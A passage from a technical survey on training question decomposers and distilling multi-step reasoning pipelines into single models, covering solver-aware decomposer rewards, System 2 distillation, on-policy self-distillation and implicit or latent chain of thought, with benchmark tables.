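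In their example, the program has to turn the list [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4]. The reference solution subtracts 2 from every number, keeps the positive ones and doubles them, so the first subgoal is [7, −1, 2, −2, −1]. A decomposer trained to copy reference subgoals predicted [7, 0, 2, 3, −1]. Three of the five numbers match, so its training loss was small. But the solver cannot write a correct step for this subgoal, because no operation in the programming language can turn one of the input's two 1s into 0 and the other into −1.

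The alternative method first trains the solver and freezes it, then trains the decomposer with an extra reward. For a proposed subgoal $O$ and current inputs $I$, the reward is

$$R(O) = -\mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{Solver}(I, O),\, p^*\big),$$

where $p^*$ is the reference code for the step and CE is the cross-entropy, which is lower when the solver gives $p^*$ a higher probability. At each training step, the decomposer samples one subgoal $O^s$ and also produces its current best guess $O^g$. The difference $R(O^s) - R(O^g)$ determines whether training makes the sampled subgoal more or less likely. If the solver gives the reference code a probability of 0.6 after the sampled subgoal and 0.2 after the best guess, the difference is ln 3, or about 1.1, and the sampled subgoal becomes more likely.

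The decomposer keeps training on the reference subgoals at the same time. Without them, it began producing meaningless subgoals, and fewer than 20% of test tasks were solved.

The table compares the two decomposers, with the same solver, on two kinds of list-processing tasks. All figures are percentages averaged over five training runs.

| | Deepcoder, copying | Deepcoder, solver-aware | Lambdabeam, copying | Lambdabeam, solver-aware |
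|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal equals the reference | 79.2 | 31.7 | 69.9 | 33.7 |
| Solver writes the reference code for the step | 73.0 | 87.2 | 54.2 | 61.9 |
| Whole task solved | 66.5 | 73.6 | 58.5 | 64.9 |

The copying decomposer matched the reference more than twice as often as the solver-aware decomposer but solved fewer tasks, so choosing between them by agreement with the teacher would pick the worse one. The solver-aware decomposer also kept its lead on programs longer than any in training (40.7% against 33.3% on Deepcoder). On a third set of tasks, where the order of the steps is fixed and there is nothing to choose, the two scored the same.

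The reference subgoals themselves worked well. When the researchers gave them directly to the solver, it solved 94.7% of Deepcoder tasks, far more than with either decomposer. Copying them fails because the copies are imperfect and the training loss doesn't distinguish harmless deviations from ones that leave the solver stuck. The worked example shows this, since the solver-aware decomposer got that subgoal right by matching the reference.

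Fewer cases support the stronger claim that the best decomposition depends on the solver. Out of 2,000 tasks, the solver-aware system solved about 63 on Deepcoder and 110 on Lambdabeam that the solver failed when given the reference subgoals. Nearly all of those solutions used a different program from the reference. One took four steps and avoided a chain of subtractions in the five-step reference.

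Zenkner and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B. They started from a fine-tuned model that solved 56 of 200 tasks. Further training by copying raised the total to 61, and solver-aware training raised it to 69. The solver-aware model solved 13 tasks that the copying model missed, and missed 5 that the copying model solved. This difference could be chance, and the test used a single training run.

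The method needs a reference program for every training task, and each new solver requires training the decomposer again. Wu and colleagues' result with GPT-4 suggests that this is worth doing when the solver is small and has a rigid set of operations. Such a solver can't work around a clumsy subquestion the way a strong solver that reads ordinary language can.

### Training both parts together

Iterated amplification trained two models at once. H′ learned to split questions only by copying the overseer, and X learned to answer them. H′ could therefore adapt to X's weaknesses only if the overseer did.

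*DialCoT Meets PPO* (2023) describes using one small model both to decompose and to solve, with different instructions for each role. The model first learns both roles from examples. In the simplest version, it writes all the subquestions and then answers them together. In another, it answers them one at a time, adding each answer to the text before the next. For the reinforcement learning stage, it also writes the subquestions one at a time, so that training can favor better reasoning paths.

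When Wu and colleagues used their distilled decomposer as a solver, its accuracy on GSM8K was 6.0%, compared with 28.4% for the ordinary Vicuna. On DROP, it fell from 26.6 to 7.9. Training the model only to ask questions seems to have made it worse at answering them, so a model that does both jobs has to be trained on both, as it is when the trainer pools the records of all modules.

Training the two models jointly with a reward is harder because the decomposer's reward depends on a solver that keeps changing. Zenkner and colleagues froze their solver and did not study joint training. They suggest that rewards covering several steps could let the two models adjust subtask size to suit each other, which they can't do when the reference programs fix that size.

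### Distilled decomposers in retrieval

A small decomposer is useful for search, because a question that combines several facts often needs a separate search for each. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Better Decomposition, Free Aggregation*, trained Qwen3-8B to split such questions in several languages, using decompositions from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. For the bridge question from Bamboogle, the output would be "What is the longest bridge in the world?" followed by "When was #1 opened?", where the system replaces #1 with the first answer. The answer to the last subquestion is the final answer, so the system doesn't need a separate step to combine results.

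The researchers kept one of the teacher's decompositions only if its last subquestion, once filled in, was close in meaning to the original question, as measured by the search system's own text representations. They did not check final answers. This filter catches decompositions that go off topic, but it presumably misses factual errors, since naming the wrong bridge would change the last subquestion very little.

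With DeepSeek-V4 Pro as the solver, the system beat the best earlier method on all three benchmarks, averaged over nine languages. Its F1 score was 60.2 against 50.3 on HotpotQA, and 38.8 against 29.9 on MuSiQue, the hardest of the three. But the system also differs from earlier methods in how it chooses documents and when it translates into English. Replacing its method of avoiding near-duplicate documents with ordinary retrieval lowered its HotpotQA score by 13.9 points. Wang and colleagues didn't run the pipeline with the large teacher's decompositions, so the results don't show how much quality the 8-billion-parameter student lost.

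The decomposer's training data covered six of the nine languages. In the other three, the system beat the earlier decomposition method on HotpotQA, but in French, one of those three, it scored 19.9 on MuSiQue against the earlier method's 31.6.

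## Distilling a pipeline into one model that answers directly

A small decomposer reduces the compute a pipeline needs, but the pipeline still has to run on every question. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) removed the pipeline at run time in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*. They had Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat answer questions using four slow procedures that make extra calls or write out reasoning, then trained the same model to give the final answers in one call. The title uses psychologists' terms for fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). The method is a single round of amplification and distillation, although only one of the four procedures splits a question into parts.

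### From slow answers to training pairs

A procedure takes an input $x$, calls the model $p_\theta$ as often as it needs, and returns some intermediate text and an answer. The trainer runs it several times on each input and keeps the most common answer $\hat y$, or drops the input if no answer wins. The trainer then throws away the intermediate text and fine-tunes the model on the inputs that remain, $K$:

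$$\max_\theta \sum_{x \in K} \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x).$$

No step requires a known correct answer, because the vote replaces the check that DSPy's bootstrapping relies on. The form of the vote depends on the task. If the answers are full sentences, exact matches are rare, so the model reads 20 answers and writes one that agrees with the majority. If the task is to judge which of two responses is better, the procedure judges each pair in both orders, and the trainer drops the pair if the winner changes.

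As with the arithmetic models that voted on their answers, agreement removes only mistakes that vary from one answer to the next. A vote can also be too lenient to filter out much. Yu and colleagues took the most common of ten answers to each grade-school math problem in GSM8K and kept 7,461 of the 7,473 training problems, but only 56.8% of the resulting targets were right.

### What the student kept

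The table compares the untrained model answering directly, the slow procedure, and the student. Scores are percentages, and the last column shows the average number of tokens the procedure and the student generated.

| Task | Direct | Slow procedure | Student | Tokens, procedure → student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining last letters | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 | 42 → 26 |
| Coin flips | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 | 112 → 50 |
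| Trivia with a misleading hint | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 | 147 → 56 |
| Judging responses (OASST2) | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 | 2,118 → 4 |
| Judging responses (MT-bench) | 28.1 | 64.5 | 72.4 | 2,063 → 4 |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 | 270 → 18 |

The first two tasks used rephrase and respond, in which one call rewrites the question and a second answers the new version. The last-letter task is to join the last letters of two words, so "Edgar Bob" gives "rb". The rewriting prompt includes an instruction to separate the two words, which is a human-written hint for this particular task. The student learned from at most 200 questions.

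The coin task describes who flips a coin and who doesn't, then asks whether it is still heads up. The student was only as accurate as the procedure, but it became less sensitive to wording. Adding "Flip means reverse" to the question raised the untrained model's accuracy from 56.1% to 66.8%, and also telling it to answer yes or no lowered its accuracy to 52.9%. The student's accuracy stayed between 74.5% and 78.9% across the same three wordings.

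For the trivia questions, a user might ask who Christopher Robin's father was and add that it was probably Roald Dahl. A first call rewrites the question without the opinion, and a second answers it. On 50 questions without a misleading hint, this procedure did slightly worse than answering directly (69.3% against 73.8%), perhaps because the rewriting sometimes drops useful information. The student got 78.6% on these, so it didn't have the same loss in accuracy, though with 50 questions the differences amount to a few answers.

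Branch-solve-merge, the judging procedure, is a one-level decomposition tree. The first call lists up to five criteria for the user's question, such as relevance or accuracy. Separate calls then score both responses from 1 to 5 on one criterion each, and a last step combines the scores. The student agreed with human judges more often than the tree did, and on OASST2 it beat GPT-4 with a chain of thought (48.7%). The student's verdict changed with the order of the responses in 12.2% of cases, compared with 30.4% for the tree. On MT-bench, whose questions come from a different source than the training data, the student scored 72.4%, just behind GPT-4 with a chain of thought at 73.8%.

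The drop from 2,118 tokens to 4 somewhat overstates the reduction in compute, because the student still has to process both responses. It does so only once, though, whereas the tree processes them again for every criterion.

### How a student can beat its teacher

A model trained on answers that are right 44.5% of the time can get 98% right, partly because a vote filters those answers first. If each run of the last-letter procedure has a 44.5% chance of being right and no two wrong answers are the same, the right answer appears at least twice in eight runs for 93% of questions. The filter drops the other questions because no answer wins the vote. A teacher that is usually wrong can therefore produce almost perfect targets, as long as its wrong answers rarely match.

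Without the filter, the student still reached 87.5%. Supervised training itself averages out scattered mistakes, because only the right answers follow a consistent rule. A student that picks up the rule will be right even on questions its teacher got wrong.

Yu and colleagues also trained the model on its own filtered direct answers, without the slow procedure. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 69.5%, so more than half of the gain on this task didn't depend on rephrasing. Some of this improvement probably came from learning the answer format, since the test counts only exact matches. The model can't have been learning a hard skill it lacked, because the training lasted just three steps.

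The coin-flip task shows the limits of majority voting, because with only two possible answers, all wrong answers to a question are the same. If the procedure's mistakes had been independent from run to run, a majority of eight would have been right on about 98% of the questions it kept. The student got 75.7%, so either the procedure kept making the same mistakes on the same questions or the student couldn't learn more from the targets. Training on filtered direct answers didn't help here either (54.5%), since a majority vote among near-random guesses is still close to random.

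For the judge, the filter is meant to make verdicts more consistent when the order changes. But it removes every pair on which the tree's verdict depends on the order, so the student trains only on examples in which order doesn't matter.

### Why it failed on math

The grade-school math student answered 7.1% of problems correctly, no better than the untrained model given eight solved examples without reasoning (7.6%). Noisy targets can't be the main reason, because a student that had learned them perfectly would have scored about 57%. The student also trained for much longer, at 5,000 steps. Majority voting over ten samples raised the teacher's score to 59.4% but the student's only to 7.4%. In the earlier experiment on separate decomposers and solvers, a smaller model's score also fell sharply, to 5.5%, when its training targets left out the subanswers.

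Yu and colleagues say only that distillation failed on math because math requires a very different kind of reasoning. A likely explanation is that each calculation needs the result of the one before. A model that writes its steps can look up the earlier results, but a model that answers directly has to do every step in a single pass through its layers. The successful tasks mostly needed a better approach to something the model could already do in one pass, such as ignoring the user's guess. The judge's five criteria don't depend on each other, so the model can weigh them at the same time.

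If this is right, wide and shallow trees should be easier to distill than deep ones. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a few tasks and one older model. Depth can't be an absolute barrier, because the addition model described earlier learned to add 29-digit numbers directly, one digit at a time. Removing written steps gradually also works better than removing them all at once.

Some of these students may also still have been doing part of the work in writing instead of answering directly. The last-letter student generated 26 tokens for a two-letter answer, and the coin-flip student generated 50 for a yes or no. Yu and colleagues discarded the rewritten question but kept the whole reply to it, which evidently contained more than the answer. The judge's four-token verdicts are the clearest case of a direct answer that kept the benefit of a slow procedure.

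### Students that write out the whole trace

Trajectory distillation instead keeps the intermediate text. The trainer joins the outputs of all the calls, or of all the agents in a multi-agent system, into one long text and trains the student to write all of it. The student reads the shared context once instead of once per call, but it can't write the parts in parallel. At the speeds assumed earlier for the 161-call transit tree, a student would take eight minutes to write what the tree produces in 27 seconds.

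Yu and colleagues tried a small version of this with the judge. They trained one student to assess each of the five criteria before giving a verdict, and another to give only the verdict. On MT-bench's eight categories, the verdict-only student did better in six, tied in one and trailed slightly in one, averaging 72.2% against 69.3%. A training example suggests why the longer output didn't help. A user complains of watery coffee, one response lists possible causes, and the assessment praises that response for considering the user's brewing method, which the user never mentioned. A student trained on the whole trace learns to write reasons like that, even though the verdict itself may be sound.

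The trace helps more on harder questions. In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, each containing a long chain of thought and a condensed final response. They tested the students on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Llama-3.1-8B scored 29.0% on it before this training.

| Training data | Accuracy | Average tokens |
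|---|---|---|
| Condensed responses only | 34.0% | 321 |
| Full traces | 37.6% | 8,741 |
| Full traces for hard questions, condensed responses for the rest | 38.9% | 7,562 |

The student trained on full traces wrote 27 times as much as the one trained on condensed responses and scored 3.6 points higher. The condensed responses aren't bare answers, so this comparison is less extreme than the one on grade-school math. For the mixture, Li and colleagues counted a question as hard if DeepSeek-R1 and a model without long reasoning gave different answers, and only 36% of the examples had full traces. The mixture's lead of 1.3 points amounts to two or three questions, but the student trained on it could usefully be told whether to think before answering. When told to answer without thinking, it scored 34.5% with about 800 tokens. The student trained only on full traces still wrote over 5,000 tokens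 when given that instruction, and the one trained only on condensed responses did no better when told to think.

The trace can be assembled from separate calls to the model being trained, without a stronger model. In *SkillFactory* (Sprague, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the model wrote 64 attempts at each problem and then commented on each one, saying whether it was right. A program kept the comments that reached the correct verdict, put several right and wrong attempts in random order with their comments, and always ended on a right one. It joined the pieces with phrases such as "Let me reconsider". The result reads as though one writer had tried, noticed a mistake and started again.

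The tests used Countdown, a puzzle in which one combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on three-number puzzles and was tested on puzzles with four to six numbers. After only imitating its own rearranged attempts, it solved 2.8%, while a copy trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces solved 11.7%. After reinforcement learning, the first model solved 25.1% and the copy 21.2%, compared with 15.8% for reinforcement learning with no imitation beforehand. The rearranged traces apparently taught the model to check and retry, which reinforcement learning could then improve. More traces didn't help in a second experiment with a larger model and harder math and science questions, where going from 1,000 to 10,000 problems lowered the average score from 42.1% to 40.6%.

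### Scoring the student's own attempts

All the students so far learned from finished text that somebody else, or an earlier version of the model, had written, so they got no practice in recovering from their own mistakes. On-policy distillation changes who writes. The student answers the question, and the teacher reads the answer and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

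$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \right].$$

Here $y$ is the student's answer, $y_{<t}$ is the part of it before token $t$, $q$ is the teacher's distribution and $D$ is a divergence, usually KL. The student trains on its own answers rather than on text the teacher wrote, so if it writes a wrong step, it learns what the teacher would write next.

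KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and the order matters when the student gives very little probability to a word the teacher often uses. Suppose the student has just made a mistake. The teacher, $q$, gives a 50% chance to "Wait" and 50% to "So", while the student, $p$, gives 1% and 99%. The forward divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, is 1.61 nats, and the reverse, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, is 0.64. If the student's chance of "Wait" falls to 0.01%, the forward divergence rises to 3.91 but the reverse only to 0.69. Training on the forward divergence therefore keeps pushing the student's probability of "Wait" up, even when it is close to zero.

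A decomposition tree can't serve as the teacher as it stands, because it doesn't provide next-token probabilities for another model's answer. One way around this is to give a model extra information and use its probabilities as the teacher's. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees a verified solution. A tree's subanswers could presumably replace that solution, but the studies below didn't test this.

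### Models that learn from their own revisions

He, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Zero*, did without verified solutions and used only a check of the final answer. Their method has two phases:

1. The model answers a question and a program checks the result. If the answer is wrong, the program adds a sentence saying so and has the model start over; if it is right, the model rephrases it. The program keeps the revisions that end in a right answer, about 6,000 in all. The model trains to write the revision after seeing the first attempt, and also to write the whole sequence of attempt, remark and revision from the question alone.
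2. The model answers new questions. A frozen copy from the end of the first phase reads each answer and the remark on whether it was right, then scores every token. The model trains to match those scores, with the reverse KL divergence.

The frozen copy is given the whole answer and its outcome before it scores the first token, so it can give an early mistake a lower score. In wrong answers, a small share of the tokens accounted for most of the divergence. In one example, these tokens were part of a faulty symmetry argument. This turned a single right-or-wrong label into feedback on particular steps. But like rollout labels, this feedback depends on what came after each step, so it lacks MONA's safety benefit.

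The average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on eight math and coding tests rose from 49.8% to 57.6% after the first phase and to 60.3% after the second. Reinforcement learning with a similar number of generated answers reached 53.1%, though it might have gained more with longer training. The second phase also halved the length of the answers. In the first phase the model had learned to write a wrong attempt and then correct it, and in the second it began to avoid the mistake. This is a mild version of what Yu and colleagues did, since the student still writes out its reasoning but leaves out the wrong attempt. Running the second phase without the first brought little improvement, because the untrained model was bad at revising.

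### Where the gains stop

With the teacher frozen, progress in the second phase stopped at around step 400. When He and colleagues then replaced the teacher with the improved student and continued training, the score on one math test rose by at least 3 more points and showed no sign of leveling off when the run ended, though they did this only once.

*Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) updated the teacher after every training step, so each step is a round. The teacher is the current model, shown a verified solution. The table shows average accuracy on four math competitions with 30 problems each. For the column labeled "with short rewrites", a second objective also trained the model on shorter rewrites of its own answers that a program had checked.

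| Step | Qwen3, 8 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion, with short rewrites | Gemma 4, 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 56.2 |
| 10 | 22.9 | 23.0 | 22.4 | 55.8 |
| 30 | 45.5 | 54.4 | 53.8 | 59.8 |
| 50 | 64.4 | 60.0 | 58.0 | 61.0 |
| 100 | 64.9 | 56.0 | 60.8 | 62.0 |
| 150 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 60.6 | 61.0 |
| 200 | 64.3 | 49.6 | 61.9 | 60.8 |

Accuracy rises steeply for about 50 steps and then levels off or falls. The smaller Qwen model lost 10 points between steps 50 and 200 while its answers grew from about 19,000 to 25,000 tokens. The short rewrites prevented this but didn't raise peak accuracy much. Updating the teacher was important for reaching that peak, since the same training with a frozen teacher got the 8-billion-parameter model only to 48.0%. The frozen teacher tended to end an answer even when the answer was wrong. As the teacher changed with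 the student, its average probability of stopping after a wrong answer fell from 90% to 41%, and it became much more likely to continue with a word like "Wait".

Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long chain of thought, and Yin and colleagues switched it off for both training and testing. With thinking on, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.1% and the 4-billion-parameter one 60.0%, close to where the trained models leveled off, and their answers were about as long as the trained models' answers. The training rounds seem mostly to have brought back an ability that the models already had in thinking mode. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached at most 26.9% after training, well below the 36.9% it scored untrained with thinking on. These results fit the earlier finding that self-training made rare successes more common without creating new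 ones, although the trained 8-billion-parameter model scored about 4 points above its thinking mode. Yin and colleagues also seem to have picked each model's best checkpoint by its score on the test problems, which makes the peak scores look slightly better than they are.

No one has yet measured the effect of repeated rounds with a pipeline. Yu and colleagues suggest running their method in a continuous loop but tried only one round. In a second round, the distilled model would have to run the pipeline itself, and training on final answers alone could make it worse at the intermediate calls. Similarly, the Vicuna model trained only to write subquestions lost most of its ability to answer them. The model that He and colleagues trained on revising and answering together kept both skills. Given a second try and told whether its first answer was right, it gained 5.3 points after the second phase,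 compared with 5.0 after the first.

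## Moving written reasoning steps into hidden computation

A student model that writes out its teacher's whole trace does better on hard questions than one that learns only the answers, but it is slow. Several teams have tried to keep this advantage without the written steps. They start with a model that writes its steps, then train it to do the same work in its hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer inside the network. This is called implicit chain of thought, or latent reasoning.

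### What fits into one pass

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, has a fixed number of layers. GPT-2 Small has 12, so when it answers directly, it computes the first token of the answer in 12 layers, however hard the question is. If it first writes 246 tokens of reasoning, each token takes another pass through the layers, and each pass can use the results of earlier passes. Up to 2,952 layers of computation can then run in sequence before the answer begins.

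Some problems need that sequence. Suppose someone shuffles five cards many times and the question is where the cards end up. Counting the shuffles of each kind isn't enough, because order matters. Swapping the top two cards of ABCDE and then moving the top card to the bottom gives ACDEB, while the reverse order gives CBDEA. With written steps, the model can note the arrangement after each shuffle, and each note needs only the previous one and the next shuffle. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth can solve this problem at any length if it writes about one step per shuffle. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, it can't do so without written steps, even if its vectors get wider as the number of shuffles grows.

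Their general result is

$$\mathsf{SIZE}[T(n)] \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}[T(n), \log n, 1].$$

The left side is the set of problems with inputs of length $n$ that a circuit of about $T(n)$ logic gates can solve. The right side is the set that a fixed-depth transformer can solve by writing about $T(n)$ tokens, with vectors of size $\log n$ and fixed numerical precision. In the proof, each written token records the output of one gate, and the next pass looks up the two values needed to compute the next gate.

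Writing out only a few reasoning steps adds little computational power, because a wide enough network can check every possible chain at once. A chain of ten yes-or-no tokens, for example, has only 1,024 possible versions. Written steps add substantial power only if their number grows faster than the logarithm of the input length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly finds a clear gain on sequential problems once the chain grows in proportion to the input.

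Written steps also give a model more information during training, so Li and colleagues tested whether this extra information alone could explain the benefit. They trained some small transformers to predict the intermediate arrangements as well as the answer, but never fed those arrangements back in as input. On the shuffling problem, accuracy without written steps was mostly around 20%, which matches random guessing among five positions. Sums modulo 7, where order doesn't matter, were much easier, and even shallow models could do them at moderate lengths.

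The theorem is about what happens as problems get longer, so it doesn't set a limit for a particular model on a particular question. A long chain also doesn't always mean a deep problem. Combining neighboring shuffles in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, reduces 1,000 shuffles to one in ten rounds. The number of rounds in a decomposition tree therefore matters more than the number of calls. The 161-call transit tree has nine rounds, so a student that answers directly has to do in one pass what the tree spreads over at least nine.

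### Copying a teacher's hidden states

Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, trained a student on what happens inside a teacher while the teacher writes its steps:

1. The teacher learns to write its reasoning before the answer. Each layer produces one vector per token, so a 12-layer teacher that writes 47 tokens leaves a grid of 564 vectors.
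2. The trainer keeps one vector per layer, along the diagonal of the grid. The vector for the lowest layer comes from the start of the reasoning and the one for the highest layer from near the end. A student learns to give the answer with these 12 vectors inserted in place of its own, just after the question.
3. Another network, the emulator, learns to predict the 12 vectors from the question alone. Training minimizes the squared distance $\sum_l \lVert \mathbf{z}_l - \hat{\mathbf{z}}_l \rVert^2$ between the teacher's vectors and the predictions.
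4. The trainer connects the emulator to the student and trains the two together on final answers.

With the diagonal, each layer has slightly more to compute than the layer below. On four-digit multiplication, the diagonal reached 100% in validation, while other ways of choosing 12 vectors reached between 29.9% and 84.4%.

Squared distance works poorly when there are several good ways to reason. If Asumi has 30 history books and 25 literature books, the teacher may write 30 + 25 or 25 + 30. An emulator that is uncertain between the two predicts the average of their vectors, which corresponds to neither. Letting it predict a separate vector for each possible token raised validation accuracy on grade-school math from 11.2% to 20.2%.

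On five-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, scored 2% without reasoning, 96% with the emulator and 100% with written steps. GPT-2 Small scored only 10% with the emulator, and Deng and colleagues suggested that it had too few layers. On GSM8K, GPT-2 Medium scored 17% without reasoning, 22% with the emulator and 44% with written steps.

Before the joint training in step 4, the emulator's predictions translated back into words that looked much like the teacher's steps, and accuracy on grade-school math was 9.4%. Joint training raised accuracy to 21.9% and made the translations unreadable, so the model did better once it stopped imitating the teacher's steps.

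Later methods also train a student to match a teacher's hidden states. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI, in which a student with a few latent steps learns to give the right answer and to match the teacher's states at chosen points. In *LoRi*, Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026) found that a teacher's states vary mainly along a few directions, and they align the student only along those. They report accuracy approaching that of written reasoning.

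### Deleting the steps a few tokens at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) dropped the emulator in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. Their method, stepwise internalization, trains a model to write out its reasoning steps, then gradually deletes the reasoning tokens, starting from the first, as training continues until none are left.

The model reads and writes numbers with the last digit first. In 12 × 34, for example, 12 × 4 = 48 appears as "8 4", 12 × 30 = 360 as "0 6 3", and the answer 408 as "8 0 4".

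| Stage | Reasoning the model writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | nothing | 8 0 4 |

By stage 2, the model has to work out 48 without writing it, but it can still read most of 360 from its own text when it adds. By stage 6 it does both products and the sum internally. With question $x$, answer $y$, reasoning tokens $z_1, \dots, z_m$ and $s$ tokens deleted so far, training minimizes

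$$-\log P_\theta\big(y,\, z_{s+1}, \dots, z_m \mid x\big).$$

The schedule deletes eight tokens per pass through the training data. Nine-digit multiplication has 246 reasoning tokens, so deleting them all takes 31 passes.

Each deletion changes the task abruptly, and training is fragile. Deng and colleagues reset the optimizer, which keeps a record of past updates, after every deletion. About 2% of the time, they also deleted extra tokens early to make the change between stages less abrupt. Even then, accuracy on seven-digit multiplication briefly fell to zero, and without either measure it never fully recovered. Deleting 16 tokens per pass failed, and deleting from the end of the reasoning worked much worse than deleting from the start. Two runs on nine-digit multiplication differed only in their random seed, but one succeeded and the other failed.

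The table shows accuracy in percent. All models trained on the same enlarged datasets, with 808,000 examples for each multiplication task and 378,000 for grade-school math.

| Model and task | No reasoning | Matching hidden states | Stepwise internalization | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 4 × 4 digits | 29 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-2 Small, 5 × 5 digits | 1 | 10 | 95 | 100 |
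| GPT-2 Small, 7 × 7 digits | 0 | – | 95 | 100 |
| GPT-2 Small, 9 × 9 digits | 0 | – | 99 | 100 |
| GPT-2 Small, GSM8K | 13 | 20 | 30 | 41 |
| GPT-2 Medium, GSM8K | 17 | 22 | 35 | 44 |
| Phi-3 3.8B, GSM8K | 28 | – | 31 | 74 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 38 | – | 51 | 68 |

GPT-2 Small multiplied nine-digit numbers 11 times as fast without written steps as with them. It could also multiply five-digit numbers, so its training method must have limited it in 2023, not its 12 layers. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) analyzed a model trained with implicit chain of thought and found that it had learned which distant digits depend on each other. Ordinary training on question-and-answer pairs doesn't lead a model to learn these dependencies.

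Multiplication is also less serial than its long written form suggests. Li and colleagues cite a proof that shallow circuits can do it, so the limit on serial problems doesn't apply. The "direct" answer to a nine-digit problem also has about 18 digits, and the model runs another pass for each one. It writes the last digit first, so each carry goes into a digit it has yet to write. A GSM8K answer is a single short number, so nearly all the computation has to happen in one pass. This may be one reason the method lost so much there.

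Deng and colleagues also tried writing the reasoning as a tree, with nine products of a nine-digit number and a single digit, added in pairs until one sum remained. Accuracy was 95% after internalization, slightly worse than with the ordinary layout. Neither layout could be fully internalized at 11 digits, but deleting only part of the reasoning still gave over 70% accuracy at four times the speed.

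Yu and colleagues' student, the earlier failure, scored 7.1% on GSM8K, but Mistral scored 38% after training on answers alone. Much of the difference seems to come from Mistral having 50 times as many training problems. Bigger models don't reliably internalize more of the reasoning. Phi-3 closed only 3 points of the 46-point gap between answering directly and writing out steps, while the far smaller GPT-2 Small closed 17 points of a 28-point gap.

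### Feeding hidden vectors back in

A third approach keeps the extra passes but doesn't write the reasoning steps as words. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called Coconut. After the model reads the question and a marker that starts its latent mode, each new pass takes the last hidden state from the previous pass as input, instead of a word generated from that state. After a set number of these "continuous thoughts", a second marker returns the model to ordinary text. With six thoughts, a 12-layer model runs seven passes, or 84 layers in sequence, before the answer starts.

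As in stepwise internalization, at stage $k$ of training, continuous thoughts replace the first $k$ written steps, and the model learns to predict the remaining text. The thoughts are trained only to help predict that text, so they need not encode the steps they replaced. Training is slow because the thoughts must be computed one after another.

The tests used GPT-2. ProntoQA and ProsQA are logic puzzles about made-up concepts. In ProsQA, the model has to find a path through a web of statements with many dead ends. The last three rows show versions that leave out part of the method.

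| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| No reasoning | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Stepwise internalization | 30.0 | 99.8 | 98.2 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Stages, but no thoughts | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Stages, with a fixed pause token for each thought | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |

On GSM8K, Coconut beat stepwise internalization but scored almost 9 points below written steps. On ProsQA, it did far better than written steps, but so did the version without the fed-back vectors. The gain on ProsQA comes from removing the written steps gradually, and the vectors add almost nothing. Written steps were also a weak baseline there, since they barely beat no reasoning. The model that wrote its steps often committed to a path too early and then invented a statement when it reached a dead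 end.

Looped models apply the same block of layers to a latent state several times, which adds depth without adding parameters (*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, 2026). *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) converts the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 into an input stack that runs once, a shared core that runs $r$ times and an output stack that runs once. The converted model then continues training on ordinary text, with $r$ drawn at random for each training step so the core learns to work at many depths.

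The extra depth takes more computation to train. *Solve the Loop* (2026) cites a report that training a looped model can take as much computation as training an ordinary model ten times its size. It also calls latent-reasoning models fragile and hard to optimize.

### Why the final answer is not enough

Coconut without the stages did no better than a model with no reasoning. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, using GPT-2 and about 386,000 grade-school problems. All their models started from one that could already write out the reasoning steps. They compared two training algorithms, which correspond to outcome and process supervision.

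One of their problems is to find how many of a company's 600 employees got neither a promotion nor a bonus, if 30% got a promotion and 10% got a bonus. The steps are 180 promoted, 60 with a bonus, 240 in total and 360 with neither.

**Outcome supervision** works like this:

1. The program lines up the question, six latent slots and the answer, 360.
2. The model fills the slots one after another with its own hidden vectors.
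3. The training loss counts only the answer.

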